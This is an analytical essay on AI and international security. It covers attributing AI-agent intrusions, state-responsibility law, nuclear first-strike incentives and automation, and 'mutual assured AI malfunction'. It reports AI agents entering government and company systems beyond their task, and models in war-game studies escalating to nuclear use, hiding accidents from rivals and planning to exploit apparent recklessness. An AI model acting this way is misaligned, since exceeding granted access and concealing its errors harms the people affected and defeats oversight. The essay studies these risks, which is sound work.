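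| Target of the incident | Chance that it is hostile, if accidents are rare (0.02 a year) | Chance that it is hostile, if accidents are common (0.18 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 50% | 10% |
| Public statistics site | 9% | 1% |
| Military network | 92% | 57% |

On these numbers, the Medicare intrusion would have looked like an accident even between rival states. An agent that entered a military network by accident would still look more likely hostile than not, although accidents had become nine times as common, so the most dangerous accidents are also the hardest to recognise.

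The calculation ignores the fact that accidents can also cluster. Many copies of one model share the same flaws, and OpenAI's agents approached several Australian government sites. A government that counted each site as separate evidence might mistake the results of a single bad training run for a campaign.

### "It was an accident"

If hostile acts now pass for accidents, a state may commit more of them. Suppose they triple, from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, while real accidents stay at 0.18 a year. A victim that has learned to assume an accident would then be wrong about 25 per cent of incidents.

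States already use the excuse of an accident for machines much simpler than AI agents. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some down. Moscow said it had not meant to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. President Trump said it "could have been a mistake". Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. The allies sent more aircraft to the eastern flank but did not retaliate, and they never publicly agreed on why the drones had entered Poland.

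Conversely, a state may disbelieve a true explanation. During NATO's air campaign in 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said the CIA had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had picked the wrong building, and had failed to catch the error because its databases did not show the embassy's location. President Clinton apologised, and a senior diplomat flew to Beijing to explain the details. The Chinese government rejected the account, and many Chinese people still do. China suspended military contacts with the United States for months but did not use force, and the two governments eventually agreed on compensation.

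A government that wants others to believe a harmful act was an accident has to do things that a guilty one would avoid. It can report the accident before the victim finds it, open its records, pay for the damage and switch off similar systems. Reporting the accident is also damaging in itself, because the government admits that it can't control its own software. The explanation becomes less believable each time it is used, and hardly anyone will accept it the third time an accident gives the government useful secrets.

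Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that autonomous systems and shorter decision times reduce the deniability that has helped great powers keep their distance from proxy wars. This may fit the Polish case, where nobody doubted that the drones were Russian. But better forensics can establish who owned a machine without showing whether the owner intended what it did.

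### When is a state responsible?

International law can attribute an act to a state even if no one intended it. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army or a ministry, counts as the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. So if an air force's AI agent attacked a foreign network, the state probably could not escape responsibility by showing that nobody had ordered the attack. Intent may still matter to whether the attack broke a particular rule, because only some rules require it.

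A private company's acts normally do not count as the state's. They do if the company is exercising governmental authority granted by law (Article 5), if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if the state later adopts the act as its own (Article 11). The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

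By that standard the Medicare intrusion was not an American act, since nothing suggests the US government was involved in the test. But the Pentagon buys models from the same companies. If it ran the same model on the same task, the intrusion probably would be an American act, and the victim might see no difference in the traffic. Article 8 also refers to a "person or group of persons" acting on instructions, which fits badly when even the company did not instruct its agent to break in. No international court has ruled on such a case.

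A state can also be responsible for failing to stop others. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said in 1949 that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, an obligation lawyers call the duty of due diligence.

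The word "knowingly" would protect Washington in the Medicare case, because OpenAI itself didn't know until August. It will protect governments less in future. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents could unintentionally intrude into government systems. After that summer's disclosures, a government with such companies on its territory can hardly claim that the next intrusion was unforeseeable.

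States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, treats it as binding. A UN group of government experts listed a similar rule in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm, and the United States has said that it sees too little state practice to call the duty binding.

For a government under pressure, the rules on retaliation may matter more. A state may take countermeasures, otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a wrongdoer stop, only against a state that is responsible for the harm. If it misjudges who was responsible, it breaks the law itself. This gives it a legal reason to wait for evidence, but a weak one in a crisis, since the court's judgment on the mines came two and a half years after the explosions.

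Space law avoids much of this argument. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object is liable for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to prove carelessness or intent, and the Soviet Union later paid it 3 million Canadian dollars. No such rule exists for AI agents. One would let a government pay for damage without admitting to an attack, though it would help little if the victim was sure the attack was deliberate.

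### Do people forgive accidents?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people can be patient if they know that errors happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one choice in eight. When cooperation paid well enough, many players let one or two apparent betrayals pass before punishing, and later went back to cooperating. The players knew the exact error rate and had only small sums at stake. A government facing a foreign AI would not know the error rate, and it would need some time to learn the extent of the damage.

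People also seem to treat cyberattacks as less serious. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less supportive of military retaliation for a cyberattack than for attacks that did similar damage by other means. In war games with national-security professionals, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that teams responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. None of these experiments presented an incident as an AI accident, so we can still only guess how voters or ministers would react to that explanation from a rival.

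Real drone incidents suggest the same. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The United States published the video, protested, and resumed its flights. Two incidents between Turkey and Russia come close to a controlled comparison. On 16 October 2015 Turkish jets shot down a drone that had crossed from Syria and that American officials believed was Russian. Russia said all its drones were accounted for, and the matter ended there. On 24 November Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the same border, and one of its two crew members was killed. Russia imposed economic sanctions, sent advanced air-defence missiles to Syria, and stayed hostile until Turkey's president expressed regret the following June.

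The comparison isn't perfect, since Russia could not have disowned the bomber. Uncrewed systems are easier to disown, which gives an attacker an excuse but also gives an injured government a way to let an incident drop.

A state does not always treat an intrusion by another country's drone as a mistake. In February 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and then bombed the Syrian site where Iranians had been controlling it. Syrian air defences shot down one of the attacking Israeli jets, and Israel responded by striking a dozen more Syrian and Iranian targets. Israel never treated the drone's flight as a mistake, and later said that the drone had carried explosives.

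## Does weak oversight give states a reason to strike first?

The governments in these drone incidents reacted to events that had already happened. A government may also attack because of what it expects a rival to do, a danger Schelling described as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Poor oversight of AI could increase that fear by making an attack look more likely than it is, or by making leaders doubt that their own forces would survive one.

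### When fear becomes a reason to attack

Suppose a leader in a crisis can either strike now or wait. If the leader strikes first, the country suffers damage L1 from whatever weapons the enemy has left. If the enemy strikes first, the country suffers greater damage, L2, because the enemy's forces are intact. If the leader believes that the enemy will attack with probability *p*, the expected damage from waiting is *p* × L2. Striking first looks better when *p* × L2 exceeds L1, or when *p* exceeds L1/L2.

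Suppose L2 is 100. If most of the enemy's missiles would survive a first strike, L1 might be 80, and striking first looks better only if an enemy attack seems more than 80 per cent likely. If AI helps a state find and destroy more of those missiles, L1 might fall to 40, which lowers the threshold to 40 per cent.

The effect also reaches the other state. Suppose State A learns to track State B's missiles while A's own stay hidden. B's threshold is still 80 per cent, but B knows A now needs less reason to strike, so B's estimate of *p* rises. B puts its forces on alert, A notices, and A's estimate rises too.

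The model leaves out most of what leaders do in a crisis, such as dispersing their missiles or negotiating. Striking first also turns a possible war into a certain one, and few leaders would do that to reduce an average loss. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis and still did not strike. The threshold can therefore show whether a change makes striking first more or less attractive, but it can't predict when leaders will attack. If both sides have submarines that the other cannot find, L1 is nearly as large as L2, and striking first would look better only to leaders who were nearly certain that the other side would attack.

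### How much a false warning matters

How much a false warning raises *p* depends on what leaders believed before. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system monitoring for signs of an imminent attack recognises 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour.

| Chance of an attack before the warning | Chance after the warning | If the threshold is 80% | If the threshold is 40% |
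|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Wait | Strike |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Strike | Strike |

Almost any leader would dismiss the alarm in a calm year, but in a crisis it could be enough to prompt a first strike. The middle row shows how better tracking of enemy missiles can make an otherwise harmless false warning dangerous.

A more reliable system reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the remaining false alarms are more convincing. If false alarms become ten times rarer, falling to 1 in 10,000, the 50 per cent in the middle row rises to 91 per cent. That is enough to move even a leader with the higher threshold.

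### Petrov's reasons for doubt

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov decided to report the alert as a malfunction. He later explained that he had not expected the Americans to start a war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not picked up any missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC that he had thought the odds of the alert being real were about even.

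Petrov certainly stopped a false report before it reached people with less time to question it. He may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but his superiors would also have seen that the radars showed nothing, and the political leadership would still have had to order a launch.

AI could weaken two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. He distrusted the system partly because of its poor record, and an officer who had watched a better system perform well for years would be less distrustful. He also considered whether the attack made sense, which software trained only to recognise a launch would not do. A military that trusted such software completely might cut the number of watch officers.

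Plausibility is not always a good test, though. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence command, NORAD, showed a massive Soviet attack, which is what officers expected a real one to look like. The data came from a training exercise that had somehow entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. AI could help with such checks by comparing many sensors quickly. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so if software cut the assessment from ten minutes to five, a leader would have five more minutes to decide.

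### Can AI find the missiles and submarines?

Michael Horowitz sets out both sides of this question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. On land, drones could watch the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and algorithms could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, has tried to train AI to track better than people do.

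But an attacker that locates a mobile launcher still has to pass on the location and get a weapon there before the launcher moves away. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 15 minutes. Submarines are even harder to target, because underwater drones are small and short of power, and signals travel badly through seawater. Watching even the known passages would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI.

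An attacker also needs to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose the enemy has 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and on average two or three survive. At 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still 40 per cent. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which might be wrong if the attacker had broken into the network that controls all the launchers.

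The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could overcome a defender's countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite his view but point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to strike. This seems right, because a government can't inspect its rival's tracking software, and its planners will probably assume it works better than it does.

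Fast conventional war could have a similar effect. If leaders fear that AI-enabled forces could defeat or kill them within hours, they may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or give field commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz counters that nuclear plans already allow for sudden defeat. He accepts that this is less reassuring where the same networks control conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on the conventional forces then threatens the nuclear ones.

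### Perimeter and other ways to guarantee retaliation

The Soviet Union feared losing its ability to retaliate, so it automated part of the decision to launch its nuclear weapons with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), someone first had to activate the system, which then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it would check whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. In most accounts, rockets would then have carried the launch order to the rest of the nuclear forces.

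Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active. In the usual account, Perimeter was only partly automatic because a person in the bunker still had to act. That person would have been cut off from the government and would have had little to rely on except the machine's readings.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if the government is destroyed has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that this was one of its purposes. The secrecy around Perimeter fits his account, because a system the Americans did not know about could not deter them but could still reassure Soviet leaders.

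Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear specialists, argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because new weapons leave too little time to respond. Few others agree, even among supporters of a strong nuclear force. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Peters would rather use language models to help the Pentagon understand how conflicts escalate.

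Uncrewed nuclear weapons raise the same trade-off. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. That endurance would make retaliation more certain, but nobody would be on board to correct a malfunction. When the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand, who was in charge of its nuclear bombers, said he liked "the man in the loop" for nuclear missions.

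### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz thinks optimists and pessimists about nuclear AI could both be right, but at different times. In his model, the danger depends on the gap between how well people believe a system works and how well it really works.

People often expect too much of a new technology. Horowitz calls this early stage the automation-bias period and considers it the most dangerous. In the warning example, suppose officers believe their system raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. In a crisis, they would think a warning was 91 per cent likely to be real when the actual probability was only 50 per cent. Overconfident leaders might also believe that AI can find all of an enemy's missiles, and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

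After some disappointments, people trust the technology too little even as it improves. Horowitz illustrates this trust gap with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. A nuclear force with the same trust gap might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. Some distrust could still be useful, because an officer who slightly underrates a good warning system is less likely to act on its rare mistakes.

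Once people have enough knowledge and experience of a technology, their expectations come to match its performance. Horowitz calls this calibration. Training can speed it up, but an accident can set it back, because officials may turn against a whole technology after an early failure.

Horowitz describes his model as notional, and not every technology goes through a period of hype. DVD players, for instance, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them. Calibration may also be harder to reach with current AI than with rifles. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, users may have to start again before they have learned how the last one fails. Officers can learn from experience how often a nuclear warning system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack, because they have no real attacks to learn from.

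Horowitz also claims that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the fewer risks they will take with AI in their nuclear forces. Automation adds speed and endurance but reduces reliability. A state that can already retaliate gains little from it, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour may accept the lower reliability.

The American and Russian cases fit the claim that more vulnerable states are more tempted to automate their nuclear forces. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation too.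 But a few cases can't establish a general rule, and he treats the claim as one to be tested in the coming years.

The type of government could matter too. An autocrat may not want to hand power to a machine but may trust soldiers even less, and automation reduces the number of people who could refuse an order. In Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), Harold Trinkunas warns that time pressure and the spread of personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates, worsen psychological biases.

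If Horowitz is right, better American tracking of Russian and North Korean missiles would make those countries' leaders less sure that their missiles would survive, and so more willing to automate warning or launch. An accident involving those automated systems could then destroy American cities, even though the Pentagon had kept people in charge of its own weapons.

### How fast is AI entering nuclear command?

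Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, is more worried about what is already happening. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into both nuclear command and conventional forces. He fears that commanders under pressure will choose from options drawn up by an algorithm and miss less obvious ways out of a crisis. He calls a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient". SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) points out that states have not agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means.

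In an interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe a slower process at the Pentagon, where nuclear uses of AI lag behind uses in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also see modest progress towards agreement that people must control nuclear weapons, including a 2024 joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as nuclear AI. AI tools increasingly produce the intelligence about a conventional war that a leader would rely on when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp's observation is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon is not hurrying to automate launch decisions, but it is less reassuring about the information a president would act on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) likewise argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons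 distracts from more realistic threats.

### Giving up control on purpose

A leader may also want less human control, because a threat is easier to believe when nobody can withdraw it. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning, unless the other does the same. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer programmed to launch would do so anyway.

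Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more effective. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some participants read that Putin had ordered his military to carry out the threat, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

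The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. Its wording specified whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. A second public study, in February 2024, dropped that language, since a real system might include an override. In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament (MPs) each responded to both versions of the threat from the second study. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the ordinary one.

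| | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

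The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

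A nine-point shift is only about ten MPs in a sample of 117, and most participants did not change their position. In the first public study, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported attacking Russian forces, depending on the threat. The experiment also removed the hardest problem in making such a threat, which is getting others to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that no state would show its enemy the code, and that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff. They expect most leaders to avoid automating launch. The exceptions would probably be leaders who fear being killed in a first strike or who are losing a conventional war.

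An automated threat both strengthens and weakens the other side's reasons for striking first. It strengthens them by adding the risk that the machine will fire by mistake. If that risk were 1 per cent a day, an enormous figure chosen for illustration, the chance of a mistaken launch during a 60-day crisis would be 45 per cent, even if nobody in Moscow wanted war. That is above the lower threshold in the earlier example. But automatic retaliation also raises L1, which raises the threshold. Attacking would then look sensible only to someone who believed that the system could be disabled before it fired, perhaps by a cyberattack, and the cyberattack itself might trigger a launch.

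### Attacking a rival's AI project

A preemptive attack is meant to strike an enemy that seems about to attack, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming too dangerous later. AI could give a government a reason for a preventive attack if it believed that a rival was close to building a system able to outthink people in almost every field.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. If leaders think advanced AI would let one state dominate all the others, those about to lose the race have a reason to attack while they still can. The incentive is stronger if the leading state cannot convincingly promise not to use its advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

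Both papers give reasons to doubt that the lead would be so valuable. A single step ahead in AI may not bring military dominance, which also requires large numbers of weapons, and a rival could catch up by stealing the model. Rendall and colleagues also do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. But the decision to launch a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

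A government might instead fear that a rival state will lose control of advanced AI. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, make this fear easier to understand. Publishing such accidents helps rival governments distinguish them from deliberate attacks, but it also gives those governments evidence that the developer is not in control.

The two fears call for different responses. If China feared that an American system might escape control, a warning backed by technical evidence might persuade American leaders to stop, because they would not want that either. A warning would achieve little if China instead feared that the United States would win, because American leaders want to win.

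Whether an attack makes sense also depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose the rival's project has a probability *q* of causing a loss of 100, and an attack would bring a loss of 20 through retaliation and other damage. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, it is worthwhile only when *q* × 0.5 × 100 is more than 20, which means *q* must be above 40 per cent. If the chance of success is 20 per cent or less, the attack is not worthwhile even if the project is certain to cause the loss. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, but the researchers and copies of the model might be elsewhere.

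States have attacked rivals' strategic programmes before. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cite allegations that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet, the computer virus discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American policy towards China in the early 1960s is a closer parallel to deciding whether to attack a major power's AI project. The Kennedy administration considered sabotaging or bombing China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about joint action. The United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

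### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to maintain stability between states, an idea it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, by covert sabotage if possible, by open cyberattack if necessary, and by bombing data centres as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument, threatening sabotage would cost a state less than an all-out race and be less likely to fail.

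Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction in name, but the threat works differently. A state with a second-strike capability can wait until it has been attacked. Under MAIM, waiting too long means losing, so states have to be ready to attack first. They also have to act on research they may not be able to see, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to detect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that MAIM deserves more study but see serious problems with it. It would probably work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres. It would also work only if all the main powers believed that their rivals would attack and roughly agreed on what would provoke an attack. A government that did not take the threat seriously might keep developing such systems until it was attacked.

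Better security for AI projects could make a first strike more likely, because a rival that can steal a model has less reason to bomb it. Companies and governments will try to protect their projects, partly with AI that finds and fixes weaknesses in their software. If they succeed, rivals lose the options of theft and covert sabotage, and only missiles remain. A state might then bomb a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a forbidden system there, and risk a nuclear response.

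Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider how such a standoff would affect AI. Governments would want systems that are good at watching and outmanoeuvring their enemies, and training AI for those tasks might make it more inclined to seek power and harder to control. But slower development would give researchers more time to learn how to control it.

It is unclear whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, would carry a higher risk of nuclear escalation than an unrestrained race, because a race also gives the losing side a reason to attack. Much depends on how well each side can see what the other is building. A government that can tell an ordinary data centre from one training a forbidden system can limit its threats to the latter. Otherwise, it must either tolerate projects it fears or threaten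 ones that may be harmless.

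## What do war games and simulations show about escalation?

No one has yet observed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI systems advising both, so researchers simulate such crises in games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's war-gaming programme at Stanford, said in an interview with the institution that a war game has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. In many recent experiments, language models make every decision instead of human players. The press also calls these experiments war games, but they measure how the models behave rather than how people do.

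Suppose an AI adviser recommends escalation in a share *m* of decisions, and people deciding alone would escalate in a share *h*. If people accept the advice a fraction *a* of the time and otherwise use their own judgement, they escalate in *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *h* of decisions. With invented values of 40 per cent for *m* and 10 per cent for *h*, people who accept the advice one time in ten escalate in 13 per cent of decisions, and people who accept it nine times in ten escalate in 37 per cent.

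Games between models estimate *m*, and ordinary war games estimate *h*. Human oversight works through *a*, which measures whether people correct escalatory advice or follow it. Most of the published evidence concerns *m*.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

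In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne adapted this list from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a score, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models received only the descriptions.

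At least one side made nuclear threats or went further in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 20 of them. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games, counting each game a model played against itself twice.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
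| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but this figure includes every game with an action that scored 450 or more, and two of those actions are only threats to attack cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. A game could therefore count towards the 95 per cent without a nuclear weapon going off.

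The figure also counts games, not decisions. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching the tactical level, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one that did. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted online, analyses Payne's data in a similar way and reports that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

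Still, these rates are high by human standards. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was to return their forces to their starting positions.

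### Did the accident rule cause the all-out wars?

Payne added random accidents to simulate the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything higher, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace its choice with an action one to three steps further up the escalation ladder. Both models were shown the action, but only the affected model was told that it was an accident.

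One objection in the online critique is that accidents could only escalate a conflict, and that they caused two of the three all-out wars. The paper confirms this. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, after choosing a final nuclear warning (one step lower) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (three steps lower) in the other. In several footnotes GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but the main text lists its original choices and makes clear that it did not. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

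If the bottom row of the table counted only deliberate choices, it would read 0, 7 and 0 per cent. One case in 14 is too few to show a difference between the models. Even a model that never chose all-out war in 14 independent games could have a true rate as high as about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The objection is weaker against the other results. Accidents may have inflated the figures for tactical use, since three steps are enough to turn a forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike. But GPT-5.2 itself chose several nuclear strikes in one of the two disputed games. The rule also can't explain why no model made a concession, because it applied only to models that had already chosen a nuclear-level action.

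The accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted the affected models to consider telling their rivals, but none did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Of the games' results, this one matters most for unauthorised acts by AI. Gemini even planned to take advantage of looking more reckless than it was. A government would have more to gain from explaining an accident, and unlike the models, it could offer evidence. But if officials asked a model to draft their message after a real malfunction, the draft might not admit the malfunction unless they asked for that.

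### What the rules rewarded

The scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. The models did not see these formulas, but they did see the resulting changes in territory.

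In Payne's game, nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not lower either side's score. A war between real states has no such score. The models' refusal to concede may therefore have come as much from the game's rules as from the models themselves. The result is still useful, because an adviser that pursues whatever measure it is given is dangerous if that measure omits civilian deaths.

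Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and reached the tactical nuclear level in only one game in six. In games with one, it won six of eight matches and reached that level every time. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with a deadline, winning two of six matches, compared with all six without one.

Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, both leaders were told that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate", which presents Schelling's reciprocal fear as a fact. In another, the losing leaders faced prison or execution. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the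 same crisis with and without a deadline would separate them.

Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the calmer games would have misjudged it. Gemini made this mistake on the final turn of two games. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, citing its record of not following through on threats, but GPT-5.2 launched an all-out attack. Accidents made both attacks larger than GPT-5.2 had chosen, but its choices were already more extreme than Gemini had predicted. Human overseers who learn to trust an AI adviser in peacetime exercises could make the same mistake.

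The pairing of models mattered too. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself, the game ended after seven turns, with nuclear use on the fourth. A state can't choose which model its rival uses, so it can't learn how a crisis would go by testing only its own model.

### Earlier models and later corrections

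The best-known earlier experiment is reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Five language models ran eight fictional countries over 14 turns. All five escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. A policy brief on the experiment from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also cites similar evidence from research published in 2021, which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

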